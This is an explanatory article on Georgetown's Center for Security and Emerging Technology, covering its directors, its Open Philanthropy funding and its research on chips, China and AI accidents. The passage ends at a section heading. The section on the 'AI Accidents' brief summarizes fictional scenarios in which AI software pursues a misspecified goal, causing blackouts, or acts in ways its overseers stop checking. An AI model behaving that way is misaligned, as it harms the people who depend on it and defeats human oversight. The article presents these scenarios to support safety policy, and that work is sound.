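# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) under Jason Matheny and Dewey Murdick

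## CSET's founding and its changes of director, 2019 to 2026

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center in Washington, D.C., within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its staff study how new technologies affect national and international security. Most of their work concerns artificial intelligence, with smaller programs on advanced computing and biotechnology. The center opened in January 2019 with $55 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Jason Matheny founded it and left for the White House in March 2021. Dewey Murdick then led it until September 2025, when Helen Toner took over.

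CSET set out to inform security officials about AI, and people disagree about whether it changed how those officials think or adopted their outlook. They also disagree about how much the center owed to its founder, and about its practice of sending staff into government, which some consider public service and others undue influence. The order in which its directors served is relevant to all three disputes.

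| Director | Title | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding Director | January 2019 to March 2021 |
| Dewey Murdick | Interim Director | March to July 2021 |
| Dewey Murdick | Director, later Executive Director | July 2021 to September 2025 |
| Helen Toner | Interim Executive Director | From 2 September 2025; still interim on 22 April 2026 |
| Helen Toner | Executive Director | Since some point in 2026 after 22 April |

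### What the center does and for whom

In its launch announcement, Georgetown University described CSET as the largest center in the United States devoted to AI and policy. Matheny said in the announcement that he had started with AI and left other technologies for later because "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply." He added that technologists and policymakers can overlook how each other's fields work. The center's staff were to work between the two groups.

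CSET's main audience is the US government. By early 2022, according to its three-year review, *CSET at Three*, congressional committees had invited its experts to testify a dozen times. Staff had also briefed the Pentagon, the Departments of State and Homeland Security, intelligence officials, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. CSET staff also helped the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, design a scheme for classifying AI systems by risk.

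Murdick told the journalist Jordan Schneider, in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that CSET takes no money from governments or companies. Schneider, in *CSET*, also counted a nine-person data team supporting more than thirty analysts. Such a team is unusual for a think tank. It buys and cleans large collections of scientific papers, patents and investment records, which the analysts use, along with the center's own translations of Chinese and Russian documents, to answer questions that officials face.

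The center grew from two employees in December 2018 to 53 full-time staff three years later. According to the director's letter in *CSET at Three*, it was founded to produce work that influences policy and to prepare the people who did that work for policymaking careers of their own. By the time of the letter, 19 former staff and students had gone into public service. A director leaving for the White House is consistent with the second goal, even if it causes trouble for the center.

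### Matheny and Murdick before CSET

Matheny came to security from public health. As a student in Chicago, he read in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year were dying of diseases that vaccines prevent, according to *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile RAND published after he moved there. He gave up a plan to work in affordable housing. Some years later, while working on an HIV prevention program in India, he learned that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. Colleagues of his had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed to him only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had urged caution about biotechnology early on. Marshall invited him to Washington, and their meeting was Matheny's introduction to national security.

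Early in his career, Matheny worked at the World Bank, Princeton, the Center for Biosecurity and Oxford, where he studied threats to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute. He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. He first worked there on better ways to detect biological weapons. He later ran a division called the Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events and the organizers pooled their answers. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018.

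Matheny worked on AI policy before CSET existed. He co-led the AI research and development plan that the White House released in 2016, according to his CSET staff biography, *Jason Matheny*. In 2018 he joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created that year to advise on AI in defense and security, and he stayed on it while he ran CSET. CSET lists the commission among the official bodies whose reports cited its research, but because its director was a member, those citations are weaker evidence of the center's early influence than citations from bodies with no ties to it.

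Murdick holds a doctorate in engineering physics from the University of Virginia and worked in intelligence analysis and software development. At IARPA, where Matheny had also worked, he managed research programs and co-founded an office in "anticipatory intelligence", the attempt to spot developments before they are obvious. He then became chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, where he had a key role in overseeing its research portfolio. His last job before CSET hired him as its first director of data science was director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

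Matheny founded CSET and gave it its purpose, but the center did not depend on him alone. While he was in charge, Murdick, who later succeeded him, largely created the data operation that set CSET apart from other think tanks. Murdick told Schneider that his interest in this kind of analysis dated to late 2004, when people asked him how it could possibly help them answer a question.

### The first handover, 2021

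CSET made Matheny's appointment public on 8 March 2021 in a tweet, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*. (The center's own timeline places the appointment in February, so he may have accepted some weeks before anyone announced it.) He took three White House titles at once:

- Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. This is a rank on the president's staff, and it indicates seniority and subject more than a separate office to run.
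- Deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. His part was the security side of that advice.
- Coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the body through which the White House coordinates the departments that deal with defense, diplomacy and intelligence.

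Press reports at the time, such as those by the government technology outlets FedScoop and MeriTalk, list the titles without separating the duties of each. In practice, the arrangement seems to have had one person working in two offices that might otherwise have worked on the same questions separately. RAND later described the job as leading White House policy on technology and national security. The AI commission had published its recommendations at the start of March, and FedScoop pointed out that Matheny would now help oversee changes he had just helped to recommend.

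In a note to staff about the departure, Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's Walsh School, wrote that in a few years Matheny had "built CSET into a major player in the field of emerging technology". He also praised the researchers Matheny had recruited and the influence of their papers. Murdick, still director of data science, became interim director.

Murdick was interim director for about four months. CSET's timeline lists him as "announced as Director" in July 2021. In August, the center's press release on new funding called him its director, as did the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, when it listed him among the new members of an expert group on 19 August (CNAS (2021)). It is unclear whether Georgetown considered anyone else. There seems to be no public record of a search, and the timeline doesn't mention one. Georgetown most likely promoted him internally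 after a short trial, but it could have run a search quietly.

Within weeks of Murdick's appointment, CSET announced more funding from Open Philanthropy and launched a biotechnology program. The new money took total funding past $100 million through 2025, so the center's main funder was evidently willing to support it under a new director. Murdick told Schneider that he had felt strongly about biotechnology. The program was hardly a break with Matheny, who had said at CSET's launch that the center would make sure it was keeping up with demand on AI before expanding to other topics. Matheny's own route into security had begun with a synthetic virus.

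### Matheny's move to RAND

Matheny stayed at the White House for a little over a year. On 7 June 2022 the trustees of RAND, a large nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US military, named him president and chief executive. He started on 5 July, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led RAND since 2011. RAND (2022) reported that its search committee had reviewed nearly 200 potential leaders and consulted staff, clients, grantmakers and donors.

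Matheny's stated priorities at RAND included two concerns that had run through his career: making democracies more competitive and preventing technological disaster. He also wanted to counter what RAND calls "Truth Decay", the shrinking role of facts in public life. He argued that China now called for the kind of deep expertise that RAND had built up on the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the RAND profile, he said he would like to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". He evidently saw no conflict between competing with a rival state and guarding against dangers to every state, and much of the argument about CSET is about whether those aims conflict.

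Matheny is still RAND's president and chief executive, according to its *Leadership* page. He spoke in that role in May 2026, when RAND (2026) announced a new head of its National Security Research Division.

### The second handover, 2025 to 2026

Murdick led CSET for about four and a half years, twice as long as Matheny. Toner succeeded him on 2 September 2025, becoming interim executive director. CSET (2025) credited Murdick with making the center "a trusted and recognized voice" in its field and gave no reason for the change.

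Murdick stayed at Georgetown but left security policy. According to his Georgetown University faculty page, *Dewey Murdick*, he is now a professor of the practice and senior fellow, and is helping to develop a project called the Academic Innovation Network. He leads research there on how students can work with AI without losing the ability to think critically or pay attention, and he is looking for models of lifelong learning that would cost less and reach more people. Matheny, by contrast, had left CSET for more powerful posts in the same field.

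Toner had been at CSET since its founding in 2019, when she joined as director of strategy. She later also ran a grant program worth several million dollars for technical research. She studied chemical engineering and languages in Melbourne, and later took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. Before joining CSET, according to its biography of her, she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised officials and grantmakers on AI policy. She then lived in Beijing, studying the Chinese AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Outside CSET, she is best known for serving on OpenAI's board. She left the board in November 2023, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive days after she and other directors had removed him.

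Hellman, who was dean for both handovers, called Toner "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up", and CSET's newsletter likewise said she helped found the center. Both times, the job went to a member of the original team. These appointments are fair evidence that CSET could carry on without Matheny. The staff numbers also support this, with more than 50 people in August 2021, about 60 at some point under Murdick, and 50 when Toner took over. The appointments are weaker evidence that the center has moved beyond the team he assembled, because nobody from outside that team has yet run it. Toner had also worked for the foundation that funded CSET's launch, a connection that neither of her predecessors' official biographies shows.

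Soon after she started, Toner told the magazine Fast Company that the director manages four groups: the analysts (the main researchers), the data team, operations, and external affairs (reprinted in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*). She held the post on an interim basis for much longer than Murdick had. CSET still listed her as interim executive director when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, more than seven months after her appointment. Her staff biography, which lists media appearances up to August 2026, now gives her title as "Executive Director", so the permanent appointment came after the April hearing, probably by the summer.

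## The funder's case for working through national-security institutions

Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first $55 million as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It spread the money over five years, partly because a new center needs a long commitment. The foundation's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is the fullest statement of its reasons. Open Philanthropy expected AI to be good for society on the whole but worried about misuse and unintended consequences. It thought advising security officials was one of the most promising ways to reduce those dangers.

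### The argument behind the 2019 grant

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments will act on AI. If the technology keeps advancing quickly, demands for government action will become more frequent, and the response could include major funding decisions or regulation.
2. The quality of advice will shape what governments do. Whether a policy helps or harms may depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so officials will need good information when the time comes.
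3. Officials in national security and foreign policy are a key audience, but they often focus too much on technological superiority, meaning better technology than any rival has.
4. Superiority does not prevent accidents. It also does nothing about emergent effects, which are harms that arise from how many actors interact. An arms race is one example. Another is a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of these kinds, and that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.
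5. A credible center that takes these risks seriously could persuade officials to do the same, and CSET's team was in a uniquely good position to try.

The first step has held up well. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen, two of the foundation's leaders, wrote that governments had begun to prioritize AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors since the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy offered little defense of the third step in 2019, calling security officials "key" without comparing them with, say, the officials who regulate commerce. It probably focused on security officials because militaries engage in arms races and launch first strikes.

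In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for the foundation, gave an example of governments reducing a catastrophic risk from technology. He wrote that in 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle those weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case only to show how large the effect of governing a technology can be, and said he was not comparing AI risks to nuclear ones. The case also fits the argument for CSET, because foundations had paid for the analysis that reached the senators.

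Toner described a more modest mechanism six months after CSET's launch, in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019). She did not expect most of CSET's value to come from brilliant new ideas. Officials have little time to compare options, she said, so a center that works out specific ones can be useful to them. She also thought that people with technical knowledge could improve decisions by raising slightly different considerations. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to the biographer Robert Caro, Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more than the others about the effects on civilians.

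### Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

Open Philanthropy credited its view of military superiority to *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to seek superiority over every potential adversary, but wrote that superiority "is not synonymous with security." Fear of a leading military's response can deter attacks but not accidents, since nobody chooses to have an accident.

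Danzig also argued that success in the race for superiority makes accidents and loss of control more likely. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another in ways their designers don't anticipate. Other countries soon acquire them, which increases the number of interactions, and some of these countries will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. He thought that nobody could estimate this risk reliably, and he expected little help from the usual remedy of keeping "humans in the loop", or having people take part in a system's decisions.

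Danzig assumes that accidents will happen. He recommends that the military shift some effort from preparing for attacks to planning for accidents, and that it design systems that fail less badly and recover quickly. He also recommends that the United States work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country releases by accident could harm Americans too. A center following these recommendations could help the United States compete while still pressing for safety, which is roughly the position CSET took.

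Danzig gave World War I as his example of an emergent effect, treating it as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. Toner said in her interview about the same war that once one army began boarding trains for the front, the others had to follow, and the process was hard to stop, though she was not certain the history was right.

The foundation had also helped pay for the report. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It recommended the grant mainly because it broadly agreed with him. Helen Toner, a member of its staff, investigated the grant. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,352 so that he could keep spreading his ideas among US officials and share them with security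 leaders abroad.

The foundation funded *Technology Roulette* because it already agreed with it, so the paper is weak as independent support for the CSET grant. The foundation disclosed on the CSET page that it had funded outreach about the report. But Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had drafted the manuscript before the money arrived, so at least one senior security figure had come to these worries without the foundation's help.

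### Matheny's account of the center's purpose

Matheny's emphasis was different when he explained the center to a wider public in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. When the interviewer asked what policymakers were struggling with, he began with competition: how the United States compared with other countries in AI capabilities, workforce, data and computing hardware. He then turned to cybersecurity, intelligence and the weapons of competing nations.

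He raised the concern with accidents when he talked about the technology itself. He thought the press exaggerated what AI could do, and that people should worry more about how brittle it was. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool or break most AI systems of the time. He wanted the United States and its allies to build sturdier systems, and to compete effectively while cooperating with other countries on safety, security and ethics.

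CSET's first research plan had three parts. The first compared countries' scientific and industrial strength, and the second covered talent and protecting knowledge from theft. The third covered how AI would interact with other technologies, including how competing nations could avoid "technological accidents and strategic miscalculation". Only the third directly addressed the problem at the center of Open Philanthropy's argument.

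Matheny's personal reason came from his time in government and had little to do with competition or accidents. He had made high-stakes decisions about which technologies to develop and which to guard against, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. He hoped CSET would give his former colleagues the help he had lacked.

His account and the foundation's are compatible, since officials will listen to a center's warnings only once it has been useful to them. But the two goals can conflict. Toner said in 2019 that CSET chose many of its topics based on conversations with policymakers, and that much of what it heard from them concerned competition between the United States and China. CSET's *Funding Policy* likewise lists two sources for its agenda, policymakers' questions and topics its own staff identify. If officials think too much about superiority, a center that answers their questions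 will also spend much of its time on it.

### What the funder worried about

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant along with its reasons for making it. It thought the grant could easily be premature because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. It also feared that CSET might prompt premature, harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI, though it believed CSET shared its caution.

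These two worries affect the value of a grant differently. Muehlhauser's post on the foundation's AI governance grants imagined a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an expected value of 40 units. Premature advice belongs in the 60 percent. Harmful regulation would reduce the expected value further. If a third of the failures did 100 units of harm, it would fall by 0.2 × 100, to 20 units. Open Philanthropy practices "hits-based" giving, in which it accepts many failures for the chance of a few large successes. That approach works better when failed grants only waste money than when they might do damage. Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation often avoided goals when it could not tell whether achieving them would be good or bad, and gave tighter AI regulation as one example.

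By 2025 the foundation had grown more confident about government action. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that there were "many policy levers" governments should use right away against catastrophic risks, though they remained skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They also said it was very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. This is a noticeable change of emphasis from the 2019 argument but does not contradict it, since that argument opposed only the single-minded pursuit of superiority.

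In its 2019 list of risks, Open Philanthropy did not discuss the possibility that CSET would come to share the outlook it had set out to correct, or that better analysis would mainly help officials compete harder. Given the foundation's view of its audience, this risk seems at least as likely as premature regulation.

The foundation's remaining specific worry was that Matheny might leave. It had checked his reputation with defense, intelligence and policy leaders, who let it use what they said without naming them. It believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. He had co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells. The foundation thought he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree". If he left, it wrote, it "would need to reconsider"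 its support for the center's future plans. CSET's staff reviewed that text before the foundation published it.

### The 2021 grants

Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021, one shortly before Matheny left for the White House and one about five months after.

| Date | Amount | Period | Director at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Matheny |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | Matheny |
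| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | Murdick |
| **Total** | **$101,920,000** | | |

CSET gave the last increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the foundation's own figure. Neither organization has explained the difference.

Muehlhauser investigated all three grants. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy identified Matheny as CSET's leader and repeated his credentials. In August it mentioned no director and did not say whether it had reconsidered anything. It said only that the money would add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI.

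The August grant is still good evidence that the foundation's support did not depend on Matheny staying. The first grant had more than two years to run, so the foundation could have waited to see how Murdick performed. Instead it committed almost $39 million within weeks of his appointment.

The renewal came too early to test whether CSET's work would stay as good or as influential under Murdick. Matheny had also recruited the team and built its reputation, so the foundation may have been paying for what he left behind. It had named both Murdick and Toner among the founding staff whose qualifications impressed it in 2019, and a director from outside that group might have had a harder time. Matheny's new job may even have helped, since CSET counted preparing people for government as one of its purposes.

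Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that "the first funding was basically a risk" and called the renewal "validation funding". In CSET's announcement, he said that long-term support let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term project deliverables. Murdick was not a neutral judge of his own center, but his point about flexibility is fair, because a think tank that depends on small contracts has to study what each client will pay for.

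### Other donors, and funding since 2025

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an important early supporter, funded CSET's CyberAI Project, which began in January 2020 and studies how AI and cybersecurity affect each other. CSET later announced that Hewlett had added $3 million, for a total of $5 million over five years. Hewlett's next award, in October 2024, was $275,000 over 12 months for the center as a whole, according to the foundation's grant page, *Georgetown University*.

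CSET's funding policy groups its donors by how much they have given. Only Open Philanthropy has given more than $10 million. Six others have given between $1 million and $10 million: Hewlett, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and an individual, Craig Falls. Smaller donors include companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, and one federal agency, the National Science Foundation. Murdick's statement to Schneider that CSET takes no money from governments or companies is therefore no longer true.

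As a rough estimate from the bands, Open Philanthropy supplied between about 60 and nearly 90 percent of CSET's funding, and no other donor gave a comparable amount. The lower figure assumes that every other donor on the list gave the most its band allows. The higher figure assumes that they all gave the least, with Hewlett counted at its known amount.

Open Philanthropy's money was to last through 2025, and there seems to be no public record of a later grant under either of the foundation's names. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) doesn't list the foundation among that year's donors. Falls and Google.org each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did Hewlett, NobleReach and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos gave less, and Danzig and Nvidia were among the smallest donors.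 CSET also invites companies, foundations and individuals to support it by joining the CSET Forum, a membership program that offers closer contact with its experts.

The 2025 gifts total at least $2.4 million, while Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 through 2025. The 2025 total could be much higher, because CSET does not say how far the two largest gifts exceeded $1 million. CSET may also have had earlier grant money left to spend. It is unclear whether the new donors can support a staff of about 50 for long.

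## What CSET published and told Congress under each director

Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to make security officials think about accidents and emergent effects as well as technological superiority. CSET's best-known work under Matheny was about competition with China. Its main brief on accidents came out in July 2021, four months after he left, though the research behind it probably began while he was in charge. CSET seems to have published less on emergent effects under any of its directors.

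### Chips, talent and technology transfer under Matheny

In April 2020 CSET published several papers on the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Officials were considering how to control the spread of AI. *AI Chips*, the technical report in the set, argued that controls would have to focus on hardware because software, data and algorithms make poor targets.

In *Why AI Chips Matter*, CSET researcher Khan (2020) explained that leading AI systems need so much computation that its price largely determines who can build them. Khan estimated that chips made with the latest manufacturing technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. Chips designed for AI were a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary ones, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. Only 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity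 could produce such chips, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled nearly all of it. Khan thought the United States and its allies could keep China from making these chips for at least a decade by limiting its access to the underlying technology.

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published with the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn (2020) used industry data on factories and equipment sales to examine the market for chipmaking equipment. They found that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held more than 90 percent of it, and China about 2 percent. They recommended that the three leading countries stop licensing exports to China of photolithography machines that can make transistors of 45 nanometers or smaller, and normally refuse licenses for other equipment they dominated. They estimated that this would reduce China's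 share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent if advanced chips were given more weight.

Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would not take over that market. In October 2022, the US government announced controls that went further. They restricted some AI chips as well as the equipment for making them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. The service does not credit CSET, and the overlap doesn't show that CSET's advice caused the controls.

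Khan's forecast has been fairly accurate for chips. In November 2025 Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC that China still lagged significantly in chipmaking because of the controls. But CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI models. The gap may have narrowed partly because the 2022 rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from cloud providers. Limiting a country's chipmaking appears to slow its AI less than Khan's cost figures suggest.

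In a follow-up, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan argued that by controlling the production of advanced chips, democracies could ensure that others used the technology "safely and ethically". This might prevent some misuse by a hostile government, but it would do little about accidents in American systems. Critics also think chip controls feed the rivalry with China.

CSET's early work on technology transfer was also about China, but its advice was less restrictive. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) studied how China obtains AI know-how from abroad. They judged that the main methods were legal and that many transfers, possibly most, were unmonitored and unknown outside China. They doubted that persuasion or penalties would make China stop. CSET listed five policy options from the report: collecting more data on transfers, setting standards for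 judging them, explaining US concerns to technology companies, encouraging skilled immigration, and expanding American science.

CSET's work on talent also favored openness. According to CSET, Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt wrote that American chip companies depend on foreign graduates, and that large new immigration restrictions would hamper efforts to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. CSET continued to give similar advice after Matheny left. *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (September 2023) recommended access to skilled foreign workers as a way to compete with China.

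Safety was a smaller part of CSET's work in these years. In June 2020 Toner and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt warned in a Brookings article that machine learning was a risky choice for high-stakes settings. That December CSET published a primer by Andrew Lohn on how attackers can manipulate machine learning systems.

### The work on accidents

"Key Concepts in AI Safety" is a series of five short papers that explain technical safety research to policymakers. The overview contrasts machine learning with older engineering. Engineers can show that a complex aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can give a similar guarantee for a modern machine learning system.

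The series spans the handover from Matheny to Murdick. Three of the papers were out by July 2021, when CSET's brief on accidents linked to them, so work on them very likely began under Matheny. The paper on specification came out in December 2021, according to CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, and the last paper, on measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are, came out in June 2024.

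The accidents brief came out in the month CSET announced Murdick as director. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, asked how AI systems could fail unintentionally and what the government could do about it. They drew on reported incidents, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and on the history of accidents with other technologies. They also wrote fictional scenarios, most of them based on real events, to illustrate three kinds of failure:

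- **Robustness:** unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In one scenario, a US missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a strike.
- **Specification:** a system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. A power company's software earns huge profits during a heat wave by constantly adjusting output, but its designers left out wear on the equipment. The turbines break and cause blackouts.
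- **Assurance:** people can't adequately monitor or control a system. Software sends New York's ambulances to a few hospitals in Queens, and dispatchers who notice do nothing because its strange decisions have worked out before.

Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the conditions they expected to make severe accidents more likely, because companies and militaries that fear falling behind will deploy faulty systems or cut back on testing. Their example was the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Open Philanthropy made a similar argument when it funded CSET.

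They recommended that the government collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, pay for standards and testing, and work with other countries. They wanted Congress to fund a national testbed where developers could run standard tests on AI systems. On China, they wrote only that preventing accidents "could even be an opportunity for engagement". Danzig had gone much further in *Technology Roulette*, calling for treaties with opponents.

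It is hard to tell how much the brief changed officials' minds, because Congress had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for reducing AI risks before Arnold and Toner published it. CSET kept working on the subject. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) set out what companies should have to report under a mandatory system. Hoffmann (2025) wrote in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that harmful incidents had surged, which suggested that current ways of preventing them might be falling short.

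CSET's work on accidents seems to have depended more on Toner than on either director. She co-wrote the 2020 article and the accidents brief, and worked on the safety series from the start.

### Murdick's data tools and testimony

Murdick's clearest contribution was in data. In October 2021 CSET released the Map of Science, an online tool that groups the world's research papers into clusters so that users can see which subjects are growing and where. CSET probably began work on it while Murdick still led the data team under Matheny. The Map later became part of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, a collection of free public tools. In May 2023 the Observatory added a research almanac that compares countries, institutions and companies by research output. The Observatory also has a Supply Chain Explorer for semiconductors.

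The tools could serve safety as well as competition. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used the Map to study work on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its decisions) and reward learning (working out what people want a system to do). They found eight clusters with a significant amount of this research, according to Acharya's (2022) summary of the same title.

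Much of CSET's work on China depends on documents that Chinese institutions publish openly, and this is a weakness. In May 2023 Chinese officials announced that they would limit foreign access to some public information, partly in response to studies by think tanks such as CSET.

Murdick argued for a much larger U.S. effort to monitor foreign science and technology when he testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 11 May 2022. *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022) is the official record of the hearing. He said three sets of policies would work best together: encouraging innovation so that the United States would "run faster," slowing its competitors in coordination with allies, and monitoring science and technology around the world. He said that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analyzing open information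 about foreign science, and that he knew of no comparable American effort.

The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, complained that agencies gave him different lists when he asked which technologies mattered most. Murdick replied that such lists are always a problem in a fast-changing field. He wanted an independent body within the government to analyze American and foreign technology. It would be separate from the intelligence agencies and use unclassified sources, according to CSET's *Countering China's Technological Development Strategy*.

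CSET had already published the idea in the autumn of 2020, when Matheny was still director, in a proposal for an open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center. CSET lists that proposal among Murdick's work. The idea also fits the first recommendation in Hannas and Chang's report, which was to collect more data on technology transfers.

Murdick's opening statement in 2022 was entirely about competition, partly because the senators had asked about China. He did not raise accidents or the danger of an arms race, although Arnold and Toner's brief was less than a year old. In mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he testified before the House Science Committee on supporting American innovation, keeping authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States in AI, and improving safety for users.

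### A center with no house view

Under Murdick, CSET did not take positions that its researchers had to share. In a CSET Q&A, Toner said that researchers could disagree "even on hot-button issues". She respected the example Murdick had set and wanted to continue the practice.

The policy makes it easier for researchers to follow their evidence, and it probably makes CSET more credible with officials of both parties. But it means CSET could not adopt Open Philanthropy's concern about superiority as an institutional position. A director could still influence what officials heard by choosing which topics to staff and which experts to hire.

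Two disputes tested this arrangement while Murdick was director, because in both a powerful company objected to what individual researchers had written.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published "Decoding Intentions", a paper on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It focuses on costly signals, statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't follow through. According to CSET, the paper describes four kinds of costly signals.

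| Kind of signal | How it costs the sender | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public commitment damages the sender's standing | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | The sender accepts the cost from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in the future | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays first but can recover some of it later | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

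CSET's *Decoding Intentions* bears directly on emergent effects, because if two states misread each other's intentions, a crisis between them can escalate even though neither wants it to. Toner and her colleagues recommended that officials practice sending and reading signals in exercises with allies and competitors. That August, CSET's Lohn and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had reported on a workshop about confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust (Lohn, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023). They listed accidents and inadvertent escalation among the dangers of large AI models.

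"Decoding Intentions" became famous for one of its case studies, on companies that release language models, which compared OpenAI unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic. "Decoding Intentions" argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, because it held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

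Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with Toner about the paper. In an email seen by The New York Times, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which draws on the same reporting. He played board members against one another to do it, according to a New Yorker account summarized in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board fired him within weeks.

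The paper clearly worsened relations between Altman and Toner, but it was probably not the main reason for his firing. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, cites the Times's reporting that board members had been quarreling for more than a year, partly over who should fill empty seats. The board also had other reasons for distrust. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In 2024 Toner publicly accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

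The episode was awkward for CSET because one of its researchers had publicly assessed a company she helped govern. Knowing OpenAI from the inside may have improved her judgment, but it gave people on either side a reason to doubt that judgment. The episode evidently did not damage her position at CSET, which made her director less than two years later.

### BGI's legal threats

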